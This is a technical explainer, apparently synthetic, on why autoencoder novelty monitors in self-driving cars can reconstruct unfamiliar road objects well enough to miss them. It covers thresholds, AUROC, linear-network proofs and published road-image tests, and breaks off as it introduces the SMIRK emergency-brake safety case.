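# When an Autoencoder Reconstructs Unfamiliar Road Objects Too Well to Flag Them

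## How reconstruction error is meant to reveal an unfamiliar object

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a much smaller internal description and then reconstruct the input from that description. In robots and self-driving cars, an autoencoder can serve as a novelty monitor, a program that runs beside the driving software and raises an alarm when the camera picks up a scene unlike the training images. The monitor compares each camera image with the autoencoder's copy and treats the scene as unfamiliar if the copy is bad.

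Driving software needs such a companion because a trained perception network gives an answer for every picture, however strange. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) describes a traffic-sign classifier that assigns any camera image to one of the sign classes it knows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car meant for Europe that encounters a Chinese sign. Such a classifier would still label the sign as a European one. Images from public roads regularly fall outside the distribution of the training images, although developers often assume that the two distributions match.

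### The network and its training

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, turns this list into a shorter list, the code. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an image of the original size. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, represents the encoder as a function g from d numbers to k numbers and the decoder as a function h from k numbers back to d, so the reconstruction of an image x is h(g(x)).

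If k were as large as d, both functions could pass their input along unchanged, and the copy would be perfect but useless. Designers therefore make k smaller than d, often far smaller. This limit, called the bottleneck, pushes training towards a compact description of the training images. For handwritten digits, that description might consist of the digit's identity, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke, though the network isn't guaranteed to learn those features.

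Most image networks use convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say five pixels by five, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. Depending on the weights, the sum may be large at vertical edges or at patches of a certain texture. The same weights apply at every position, so a layer that responds to an edge on the left of the road responds to the same edge on the right. Each layer has many grids, and each later layer applies its own grids to the previous layer's output. If the grid moves two pixels at a time, the picture shrinks. The decoder runs a similar process in reverse, gradually enlarging the picture.

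*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) shows how far an autoencoder can compress an image. Its encoder takes in a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, or 39,600 numbers. Five convolutional layers reduce these to 1,152, and a few fully connected layers, in which every input feeds into every output, reduce them to a code of 25. The decoder must reconstruct the whole road scene from those 25 numbers. The team also tried codes of 15, 50, 100 and 400, and chose 25 because it fitted their data best while still producing realistic images.

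Training needs a measure of how far the copy is from the original. The usual one is the mean squared error. For an image x with K pixel values and its reconstruction x̂,

MSE(x, x̂) = (1/K) · Σₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)²

Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A pixel that should be 0.5 and comes out as 0.6 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that comes out as 0.9 adds 0.16, so large mistakes weigh much more than small ones. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which lowers the total error over the n training images:

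minimise over g and h:  Σᵢ MSE(xᵢ, h(g(xᵢ))),  i = 1, …, n

Nobody has to label anything. A few hours of ordinary driving footage will do, and this is much of the method's appeal.

### From error to alarm

To build the monitor, engineers first collect normal data, meaning images of the kind of driving the system should handle. If the monitor will guard a particular perception network, Rausch and colleagues train the autoencoder on the same images that trained that network. After training, they run these images through the autoencoder again and record each reconstruction error. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the value below which 99 per cent of the errors fall. On the road, the monitor flags every new image whose error exceeds the threshold. The vehicle can then slow down or switch to a simpler, safer controller, and it can store the image for the next round of training.

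The recipe requires no examples of novel objects, and *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) recommends it as a way to choose a threshold that takes little effort. However, it produces false alarms, because by construction about one training image in a hundred lies above the threshold. The camera on Amini and colleagues' car delivered roughly 30 frames a second, so the same share of frames would give about 18 alarms a minute on ordinary road, though they would arrive in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. Lowering the threshold to the 95th percentile catches more novelty but raises the false alarms to about 90 a minute.

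### Where the idea came from

Later authors usually credit this approach to *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995). Its system, Hippo, learned only from positive examples of a concept. It then classified new cases by how well it could reconstruct them, on the expectation that it would reconstruct positive cases accurately but not negative ones. According to Rausch and colleagues, Hippo's threshold was a function of the largest error on any training example. One unusual image in the training set can push such a threshold very high, which is a good reason to prefer a percentile.

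Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes a slightly older version for real roads. A small network steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University from images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs that had to reproduce the input image, and measured the match by correlation instead of squared error. He tested a network trained on one-lane driving over a quarter of a mile in which a single-lane path became a two-lane street. Its reconstruction error closely followed its steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. The vehicle used the signal to set its speed and to choose between networks for different roads. Pomerleau explained that the method worked because the network had few hidden units and trained on a narrow range of situations, often no more than half a mile of road, so it could not encode arbitrary pictures faithfully. Later monitors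 have not always kept these two constraints.

Richter and Roy (2017) introduced the percentile rule in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. Their robot used a neural network to avoid collisions and an autoencoder to detect when that network was reliable. In familiar kinds of surroundings it drove 50 per cent faster than a cautious baseline, and in novel ones it reverted to the cautious behaviour while it gathered new training data. The setting was a simple one, which Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) describe in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* as a model race car in a hallway. They report that Richter and Roy did not expect a pixel-by-pixel error to work on scenes as varied as real driving.

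Amini and colleagues applied the approach to a full-size car, using about four hours of driving around Boston. They trained on daytime images and tested on images taken at night. The monitor flagged 97 per cent of the night frames, and all of the frames from a camera fault that upset the white balance. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile, where the basic recipe uses the 99th, and they also replaced its plain squared error. Their network was a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of plausible values for each number in the code. The monitor drew 20 codes from those ranges, decoded them all, and divided the absolute error at each pixel by how much the 20 pictures disagreed there. The pictures disagreed most around nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and roadside snow, which contain details that a code of 25 numbers can't hold. The score therefore discounts errors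 around other vehicles, which makes sense for judging whether a whole scene is familiar but makes it less suited to spotting a strange vehicle.

### What the training leaves open

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over the training images only. This lowers the error on normal data, but no term in the objective raises the error on anything outside it. The monitor therefore assumes that, as a side effect, a network trained on ordinary roads will reconstruct everything else poorly. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, say that the network will "likely" reconstruct an anomaly poorly because it has not trained on similar samples. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* shows that this assumption can fail, with perfect reconstruction of data far from anything normal.

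Whether an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar scene badly depends on what has changed in the picture. Nightfall alters the brightness and contrast of nearly every pixel. Hodge and colleagues class the use of a day-trained vision model at night as a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. A decoder that has only ever produced daylight scenes has a fair chance of getting the whole night image wrong. An overturned trailer on a clear afternoon changes much less of the picture. The sky, asphalt and lane markings look as they did in training. Even the trailer is made up of straight edges, painted metal, rubber and shadow under familiar light, all of which are common in the training images, so a network that has learned to copy these parts may well copy the trailer too.

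Most of the early successes, including the night frames and the camera fault, involved changes to the whole picture. In another test, Richter and Roy trained on handwritten digits and treated letters in unusual fonts as novel. When Rausch and colleagues repeated it, their autoencoder passed all of a hundred digits and flagged all of a hundred letters, which they attributed to the large structural difference between the two sets of images. But when they withheld three digits from training and used those as the novel class, the same kind of monitor passed 83 per cent of the novel images.

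In an invented example, a monitor averages the squared reconstruction error over each frame and flags scores above 0.020. Ordinary daytime frames score around 0.010. A night frame scores 0.090, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.3 at every pixel, so the monitor flags it. In another daytime frame, a vehicle of a kind absent from training fills a fifth of the picture. The network reconstructs the road with its usual squared error of 0.010 and the vehicle slightly worse, at 0.020. The score is 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.012, so the monitor passes the frame.

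Small objects are also harder to flag because the score averages the error over the whole frame. Suppose a pedestrian covers one per cent of the frame and the network gets every one of those pixels completely wrong, white for black. If the rest of the frame has an error of 0.010, the score is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, which is still under the threshold. Scoring the image in patches would fix this, but it would help much less with the vehicle, because the network reproduces the vehicle's patch nearly as well as the road.

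The frame with the vehicle is a missed detection, or false negative: a novel input that scores below the threshold. A false alarm, or false positive, is a normal input that scores above it, such as an ordinary frame with low sun in the lens that scores 0.022. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it to 0.011 would flag the vehicle, but it would also flag a good share of normal traffic.

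Because the choice of threshold is partly subjective, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on it. The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen normal one. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains this interpretation for medical tests, which rank diseased patients against healthy ones. An AUROC of 1 means that every novel image scores higher than every normal one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

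If four normal frames score 0.008, 0.011, 0.013 and 0.022, the night frame, at 0.090, scores higher than all four, and the frame with the unseen vehicle, at 0.012, scores higher than two. The novel frame therefore has the higher score in six of the eight comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC would be 1 for the night frame alone and 0.5 for the vehicle frame alone.

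## Why an autoencoder can copy what it has never seen

An autoencoder's output for an unfamiliar image depends on how the network is built, and for the simplest networks a short calculation gives that output.

### A proof for linear networks

Suppose an autoencoder takes pictures of only two pixels, and its encoder and decoder are linear, meaning that they only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the products. The normal data lie near the origin and close to the diagonal, the line where the two pixel values are equal. If the code is a single number, the encoder learns to store the average of the two values and the decoder learns to output that average twice, so every reconstruction lies on the diagonal.

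| Input | Code | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.1), a normal point | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.01 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the monitor flags (2, 0), which is quite near the normal data, but passes (100, 100), which is far from it. The error depends only on how far an input lies from the diagonal.

The same holds for pictures of any size. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are directions in the space of images, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. The encoder computes g(x) = Vᵀx and the decoder computes h(y) = Vy. Take any list c of k numbers and build the image a = Vc. Then

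h(g(a)) = V Vᵀ V c = V c = a

and the error is zero. The images that one can build this way form a flat k-dimensional subspace, which in the two-pixel example is the diagonal. The list c can be as long a vector as one likes, and Vc has the same length as c. If all the training data lie within a distance R of the origin, any c longer than R + δ gives an image more than δ away from every training image, and δ can be a million.

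Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give a version of this proof and trace it to work by Bourlard and Kamp in 1988. The proof applies to networks that engineers train in practice, because Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that a fully trained linear autoencoder uses the k directions in which the training data vary most. Extra linear layers don't change this, since several linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. Constant offsets only shift the subspace so that it passes through the average training image.

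A camera can't produce a pixel value of 100 when white is 1, but the problem also occurs between 0 and 1. If every two-pixel training picture were dark grey, with both values around 0.2, the autoencoder would still reconstruct a white picture at (1, 1) with zero error.

### Networks that can bend

Real autoencoders add a nonlinear step after most layers, so the set of possible reconstructions can curve to follow the data. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on. Within the training data, different inputs switch different units on, which produces the curve. Bouman and Heskes argue that no more units switch beyond the edge of the data, so the network can behave like a linear one again. They prove this for data on the diagonal, where an offset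 keeps the ReLU autoencoder's single unit on for all normal inputs and the network copies (100, 100) as before. For more complicated data, they rely on experiments.

In these experiments, small networks, each with a code of one number, were trained on clouds of a hundred points in a plane. With a single cloud, the network reconstructed points almost perfectly in an area well outside the training data, with lower error than over much of the cloud itself. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but the error was still low enough to be a problem. Such areas were even larger when the training points were scattered along a curve. When the training data formed two separate clouds, the error was also low in part of the empty gap between them.

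Sigmoid units mostly avoid the first problem because their output levels off for large inputs, so the decoder can't keep matching inputs that are farther and farther from the training data. They still have the second problem. Bouman and Heskes found a strip of low error between the two clouds, where the sigmoid that reconstructed one cloud overlapped with the sigmoid that reconstructed the other. Networks with many sigmoid layers are also hard to train, so image autoencoders generally have ReLUs inside and a sigmoid only at the output, to keep brightness between 0 and 1.

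Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder of this usual design on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of just two numbers, so each code is a point on a plane. They went over the plane point by point, decoded each point into a picture, ran the picture back through the autoencoder and recorded the error. Near the point (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region of the training digits, they found a picture with an error of 0.014. It shares some features with the training digits but doesn't resemble any of them. The best-reconstructed normal image had an error of 8.47, about 600 times as high. (Both figures are presumably sums over pixels, since the mean of squared differences between brightness values from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1.) Any error threshold that accepts even one normal image would therefore accept this picture too.

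A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a similar blind spot where the two classes met. The image from that spot was a mixture of a 0 and a 1, and its error was 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal image was 1.61. Another area of low error was harmless because it contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the monitor to accept.

Both troublesome pictures came from a deliberate search for the worst case. The decoder had drawn them itself, so it was certain to be able to draw them, whereas it may not be able to draw a real object. The experiment proves that blind spots exist in image networks, but it doesn't estimate how often a real object would fall into one. Bouman and Heskes could not always find a blind spot easily, depending on the random starting weights and on which digits counted as normal. Some blind spots disappeared after one pass through the training data and came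 back after the next. An engineer who has to approve a monitor can't tell whether its network has a blind spot by testing it only on normal data.

Ordinary unseen digits can score low too. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, were interested in perception systems for autonomous vehicles but tested on digits. They trained a network with a code of 16 numbers on 0s alone, and it reconstructed some other digits better than at least 48 per cent of the test 0s. Their explanation is that these digits lie close to the surface of possible reconstructions, a curved version of the diagonal, but in a part of it far from the training images. Such digits were exceptions, and the network's AUROC was 0.979. They suggested adding a second score, the distance of an image's code from the training codes, which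 usually helped. Bouman and Heskes doubt that such distances are always reliable, because an anomaly's code can lie close to the codes of normal data.

### Mixtures of several familiar kinds

Road images contain many kinds of object, so they have many gaps like the one Bouman and Heskes found between two clouds. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) analyses these gaps using the learned range, the set of all images that a trained autoencoder can output.

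Suppose each input is three numbers and there are two normal kinds of input. Vans lie along the first axis, at points (a, 0, 0), and buses along the second, at points (0, b, 0). The union of the two kinds is these two lines. Their span is every sum of a van point and a bus point, which is the whole plane of points (a, b, 0). The point (3, 3, 0) is in the span but is 3 units from the nearest van or bus.

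A linear autoencoder that reproduces all vans and all buses must also reproduce every mixture of them. For a linear network, the reconstruction of a sum is the sum of the reconstructions, so

h(g(3, 3, 0)) = h(g(3, 0, 0)) + h(g(0, 3, 0)) = (3, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 0) = (3, 3, 0)

and the mixture has zero error. The monitor can still flag (0, 0, 3), which lies outside the plane. But if all the novel objects happen to be mixtures, every input scores zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

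A nonlinear network can avoid this by restricting its learned range to the two lines. When it receives (3, 3, 0), it can then output (3, 0, 0), for a mean squared error of 3. Yamaç and colleagues compared a linear network and a ReLU network with codes of the same size in a toy test on two lines of normal data. On novel points from the lines' span, the linear network had an AUROC of 0.456 and the ReLU network had 1.000.

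A nonlinear autoencoder can learn to output only normal objects, but training on normal data doesn't guarantee that it will. A network that can output vans, buses and all their mixtures has the same training error as one that can output only vans and buses. The second is the better monitor, because the extra outputs can only help the first match an unfamiliar object. To favour the smaller range of outputs, Yamaç and colleagues add a training term that pushes reconstructions away from deliberately damaged inputs.

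Their geometry applies to reconstruction error only if the network outputs the image in its learned range that is nearest to the input. An ordinary autoencoder may not do this. Its encoder can give an unfamiliar image a poor code even when a better one exists, which makes the error larger than the distance to the learned range. A novel vehicle inside the learned range may therefore still be flagged if the encoder gives it a poor code.

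Yamaç and colleagues also tested real digits, again with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal ones. They used a two-stage model with a second autoencoder inside the first, and set the threshold at about the 97th percentile of errors on normal digits. The error between image and reconstruction flagged 95 per cent of the 0s and 97 per cent of the 2s, but only 12.3 per cent of the 1s and 10.1 per cent of the 9s.

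Yamaç and colleagues give different reasons for the two failures. They place the 1s in the span of the normal digits but outside the union. A second score, which measured how much the inner autoencoder changed the code, supports this. It flagged 57.6 per cent of the 1s but only 4.9 per cent of the 9s. They conclude that a 9 is hard to detect because it is close to a normal digit when compared pixel by pixel. A smaller learned range would do little to help detect a novel object of that sort, because the normal images are already near it.

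### Familiar parts in unfamiliar objects

A convolutional network works with pieces much smaller than a whole van or bus, such as edges and patches of texture. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) think an autoencoder is very likely to reconstruct an anomaly well if the anomaly shares such local patterns with the training images, or if the decoder is powerful enough to turn abnormal codes into good pictures.

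How freely a network can recombine the pieces depends on the form of its code. Some convolutional autoencoders, including one that Yamaç and colleagues tested on photographs, keep the code as a grid in which each cell represents one small region of the picture. Suppose the grid has 100 cells and the decoder has learned 50 appearances for a cell, such as asphalt, sky, part of a wheel or a strip of painted metal. If each cell can take any appearance regardless of the others, the decoder can output 50¹⁰⁰ pictures, or roughly 10¹⁷⁰, and driving footage could contain only a minute fraction of them.

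An overturned trailer would count as unfamiliar, although only the arrangement of its parts is new. A convolutional decoder that can draw a wheel at the bottom of a vehicle can also draw one at the top. Similarly, the network could reconstruct a pedestrian in a wheelchair from wheels, clothing and a face that appeared separately in the training images, even if none of those images contained a wheelchair.

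A code without a grid allows much less of this copying. The 25 numbers in Amini and colleagues' code are far too few to describe each region separately, so a strange vehicle would probably come out blurred or as something more ordinary. But the network also makes errors on familiar vehicles, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those may also miss the strange one.

This account of trailers and wheelchairs is an inference from how convolution works. The proof about spans covers linear networks, and Gong and colleagues gave shared parts as a reason to build a different kind of autoencoder but didn't measure their effect on road scenes. Some of Denouden and colleagues' results are consistent with the account. With the best code size for each digit, their network trained on 1s had an AUROC of 0.999, while their network trained on 8s had 0.778. A network trained only on 1s learns little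 besides straight strokes. An 8 has curves in every direction, and a network may be able to piece together other digits from them, though Denouden and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why simple images score low

A picture unlike anything in training can also have a low reconstruction error because it contains little fine detail. An autoencoder with a limited code reproduces smooth areas more accurately than fine texture, so much of its error on an ordinary road image comes from things like foliage, gravel and lettering. A picture with less of this detail can have a lower error than an ordinary road image.

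Yamaç and colleagues measured this with blurred video frames. They report peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of reconstruction quality in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

so a higher value means a smaller error, and each extra 10 decibels (dB) divides the squared error by ten. They ran 200 sharp frames and heavily blurred versions of the same frames through two autoencoders that had no special protection against unwanted reconstruction.

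| Autoencoder | PSNR on sharp frames | PSNR on blurred frames | AUROC, with blurred frames as novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 27.59 dB | 37.01 dB | 0.035 |
| Plain | 63.04 dB | 62.72 dB | 0.572 |

The variational autoencoder's error rose with the amount of detail in the picture. It reconstructed the blurred frames 9.42 dB better than the sharp ones, with about 8.7 times less squared error. The AUROC was 0.035, meaning that the blurred frame looked more normal than the sharp one in nearly every comparison. The effect grew steadily with the amount of blur. Random noise, which adds fine detail, had the opposite effect. On a set of 24 photographs, it lowered the same network's PSNR from 26.49 to 18.86 dB, and the AUROC was 0.998.

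These results don't show how a monitor trained on roads would score a blurred frame. Yamaç and colleagues took the variational autoencoder ready-made from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and did not train it on their own normal images. They did train the plain autoencoder, on 8,693 clean photographs, but its code was three quarters the size of the image, so it compressed very little. At 63 dB, the typical error is about 0.0007, less than a fifth of the smallest brightness step in a standard 8-bit image. The network copied both sharp and blurred frames almost perfectly, and the tiny remaining errors did not reliably distinguish them.

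On the road, the same effect could hide an object with large plain surfaces. Suppose an ordinary frame has a reconstruction error of 0.010 throughout, and the blank side of an unfamiliar trailer then covers a fifth of it. If the network reconstructs the blank surface with an error of 0.004, the frame's average error falls to 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0088, so the frame looks more normal with the trailer than without it. Any threshold low enough to flag the trailer would also flag the ordinary frame.

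### The dispute over the "identical shortcut"

Much of the research on unwanted reconstruction concerns cameras that inspect factory products for defects. The usual explanation in that research is the "identical shortcut", in which the network learns to copy its input straight to its output, whatever the input contains. This explanation goes back to *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, in which You, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained single networks on 15 categories of product at once. Their networks reconstructed features, the internal activations of another network already trained to recognise images, whereas an ordinary autoencoder reconstructs pixels.

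You et al. checked the networks every ten passes through the training data. The training error kept falling, but detection reached a peak and then became much worse. When they turned the reconstructed features back into pictures, the defects were still there. They then trained the same type of network on each category separately, and detection kept improving as the error fell. They interpret this to mean that it is much easier for a network to copy its input than to learn what 15 kinds of product look like. If they are right, road monitors are at particular risk of copying unfamiliar objects, because ordinary traffic is more varied than 15 kinds of product photographed in a factory.

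A layer with as many outputs as inputs computes y = xw + b, where w is a square matrix of weights and b is a list of offsets. Training pushes y towards x. The shortcut is to set w to the identity matrix and b to 0, which makes y equal x for every input, including those with defects. A convolutional layer can do the same by setting the central weight of each grid to 1 and the others to 0, so that each pixel passes through unchanged. *ADTR* (2022), which also concerns feature reconstruction, makes the same argument.

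The argument assumes that no layer is narrower than the input. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) calls the shortcut explanation erroneous because it overlooks the size of the code. Suppose the network has n numbers just before the code and k numbers in it, with linear layers W₁ leading into the code and W₂ leading out. Copying every input through the code requires W₁W₂ to equal the n-by-n identity matrix. Cai and colleagues count n² equations and 2nk unknown weights, and conclude that this is impossible if k is less than n/2. A standard argument from matrix rank gives a stronger result. W₁W₂ has rank at most k, while the identity matrix has rank n, so perfect copying of every input is impossible whenever k is smaller than n.

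Cai and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, using a network with n = 1,024. Reconstruction errors fell as they enlarged the code, then stopped falling once it passed 512 numbers. Even then, the errors were lowest on the training images, higher on new healthy images and highest on diseased ones, so the network was not copying everything. But networks with small codes still reconstructed some diseased regions, which Cai and colleagues attributed to neural networks' ability to generalise. They recommend a code just large enough for the information in normal images. According to *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods on medical images, researchers still have to find that size from test results.

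Bouman and Heskes chose their two-number code with this debate in mind. A code that small can't carry a whole image, yet their network reproduced the constructed digit almost perfectly. They conclude that the identical shortcut did not cause this.

The two sides are mostly describing different networks. Yamaç and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder with a very large code on photographs, and it copied almost anything smooth or sharp, much as You and colleagues would predict. Bouman and Heskes's network could output only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but some of those images looked like none of the training digits. A road monitor fails if it copies the unfamiliar vehicle in front of it, and limiting the code enough to stop it from copying every image doesn't guarantee that it can't copy that vehicle.

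The shortcut remains the standard explanation in industrial inspection, and *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls it a fundamental challenge for reconstruction-based methods. In *BoRAD*, Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) apply the term more loosely to any network with so much capacity that nearly all the input's information reaches the decoder.

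## What tests on road images have found, and how a test can hide the failure

Few researchers have trained an ordinary autoencoder on road images and then tested it on kinds of object that those images did not contain. In most of these tests, it detected such objects badly. Recent benchmarks tend to leave the plain autoencoder out. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detection methods on simulated road scenes, none of which reconstructs pixels. The paper treats it as well established in other fields that autoencoders reconstruct anomalies with surprisingly low error. The direct evidence from roads is therefore mostly several years old, and some of it comes from tests that could make a failing monitor look good.

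### Highway patches and thumbnail photographs

In *Limiting the Reconstruction Capability of Generative Neural Network Using Negative Learning*, Munawar, Vinayavekhin and De Magistris (2017) of IBM Research in Tokyo tested an autoencoder using a dashboard video of Japanese highways. They chose a stretch of 9,000 frames with a clear view of the road and cut 24,800 grey patches of 32 by 32 pixels from the middle of the road, skipping patches without any features. Their novel inputs were 500 grey images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of thumbnail photographs of animals and vehicles. The autoencoder reduced each image's 1,024 pixel values to 512 numbers, then expanded these back to 1,024 values. They used a random 70 per cent of the data for training and the rest for testing.

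With ordinary training on the road patches alone, the AUROC stayed near 0.875 over 100 passes through the data. Detection didn't improve because the network got better at reconstructing both the road and the CIFAR-10 images, which it had never trained on. The large code probably explains much of this, since neighbouring pixels are so alike that 512 numbers can describe most small photographs quite well.

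The team then modified the training so that it also raised the error on some of the CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC rose to about 0.96. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the test images came from the same small collection as the images used in training. Munawar and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the modification using the AUROC. The random split may have raised the scores of both versions, since it puts patches from neighbouring frames of one video into both the training and test sets. Images of normal road from a different highway would probably have produced larger errors.

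### From AUROC to missed objects

An AUROC of 0.875 can overstate how well a monitor would work in a car. The score covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag half of all ordinary traffic, while a monitor in a car has to use a single strict threshold.

To estimate how many novel inputs a monitor would catch there, suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve, and that the scores of novel inputs follow another bell curve of the same width with a higher centre. The AUROC then fixes the distance d between the two centres, measured in standard deviations:

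d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If 1 per cent of normal inputs exceed the threshold, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score of normal inputs, and the monitor detects a share Φ(d − 2.33) of novel inputs. For an AUROC of 0.875, d is 1.63, so the monitor detects Φ(−0.70), or 24 per cent, of novel inputs.

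| AUROC | Novel inputs detected at 1% false alarms | Novel inputs detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 3% | 13% |
| 0.875 | 24% | 49% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 95% |

On this estimate, the ordinary highway autoencoder would miss about three quarters of the novel images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the modified one would miss 44 per cent. Even that rate is lenient, since it means about 18 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second.

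Real scores rarely follow two equal bell curves, so the table is only a rough guide. The next experiment provides a check on the table's accuracy.

### Withholding motorcycles, bicycles and trains

A cleaner test leaves certain objects out of the training images and then measures how well the monitor finds them. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) did this with Berkeley DeepDrive, a large set of real driving images in which every pixel has a class label. They removed all images with motorcycles, bicycles or trains, trained on the remaining 6,280, and tested on 810 images that contained at least one of these objects. They also built a simulated version with 5,125 training images and 1,500 test scenes. The test scenes contained objects that don't belong on a street, drawn from 250 object models including kangaroos, bathtubs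 and helicopters.

The autoencoder scored each pixel by its reconstruction error. The AUROC was 0.640 on the real images and 0.661 on the simulated ones. To catch 95 per cent of the novel pixels, the monitor would have had to flag 74 per cent of the normal pixels in the real images and 92 per cent in the simulated ones. The best of five other scores, all from a network trained with class labels, had an AUROC of 0.926 on the real images and 0.893 on the simulated ones.

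With these AUROCs, the bell-curve assumption predicts false-alarm rates of about 87 per cent for the real images and 85 per cent for the simulated ones. The first is 13 points too high and the second 6 points too low. Part of the gap may arise because Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure image by image and then averaged the results. The simulated set has the higher AUROC but also the higher false-alarm rate, so a higher AUROC doesn't reliably indicate fewer false alarms.

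Another of their measures, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare novel pixels are. A monitor that scores pixels at random gets a value roughly equal to the share of pixels that are novel. In the real images that share averaged 0.83 per cent, and the autoencoder scored 0.7 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe all their methods as substantially better than chance, but on this measure the autoencoder doesn't seem to be.

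They suggest that street scenes vary too much in layout and lighting for a method that works on factory products. But a per-pixel AUROC can't show whether their result came from the network copying the motorcycles well or from it copying familiar things, such as foliage and lettering, badly. The network's code was a grid, which makes good copying of unfamiliar objects plausible but doesn't prove it happened.

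### A motorcycle in the reconstruction

Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, also using Berkeley DeepDrive. They withheld riders, trains, motorcycles and bicycles from the 6,239 training images, then tested on 902 normal and 957 novel images.

Their network was GANomaly, an autoencoder that trains against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from reconstructions, and the autoencoder learns to make that difficult, which makes its reconstructions more realistic. A second encoder compresses the reconstruction into a code, and GANomaly scores the image by the distance between this code and the original image's code, rather than by pixel error. If the network leaves the motorcycle out of its reconstruction, the two codes should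 differ.

The network did not leave it out. In an example that Habib and colleagues print, a motorcycle stands in the bottom corner of the picture, and the network reconstructed it as well as the familiar classes, without any distortion. They give this as one reason why the monitor failed. With the original GANomaly score, it flagged 3 of the 957 novel images. It also flagged 16 of the 902 normal ones, so an alarm was more likely on an ordinary street than on one with a novel object. They tried a second score that used the same encoder for the original and the reconstruction. It flagged about half of the images in each group, which is what tossing a coin would do. (This follows the paper's text. The captions under its two results tables swap the formulas.)

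For the first of these scores, the paper lists a sensitivity of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.64, even though the monitor missed 954 of 957 novel images. Sensitivity is the share of a target class that a detector finds, and F1 combines it with precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The figures are high because the calculation treats normal images as the target class, and the monitor passed nearly every image, whether normal or novel.

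Some of the 954 misses are not evidence of unwanted reconstruction. Habib and colleagues show an image labeled "train" in which no train is visible, others in which the novel object is tiny or partly hidden, and another in which the train looks much like a building. The novel objects also took up far fewer pixels than the familiar ones, which makes them easy to miss when the whole picture gets a single score. The motorcycle shows that the network could copy an unfamiliar object, but it is unknown how many of the misses have that cause.

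### An emergency brake in a simulator

An autoencoder's best results with unfamiliar objects on a road come from a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, for an automatic emergency brake called SMIRK. A detection network looks for pedestrians in the camera image, and an autoencoder checks each detection. If the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. The check is meant to prevent needless braking for things that aren't people, and the team tested it with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids.

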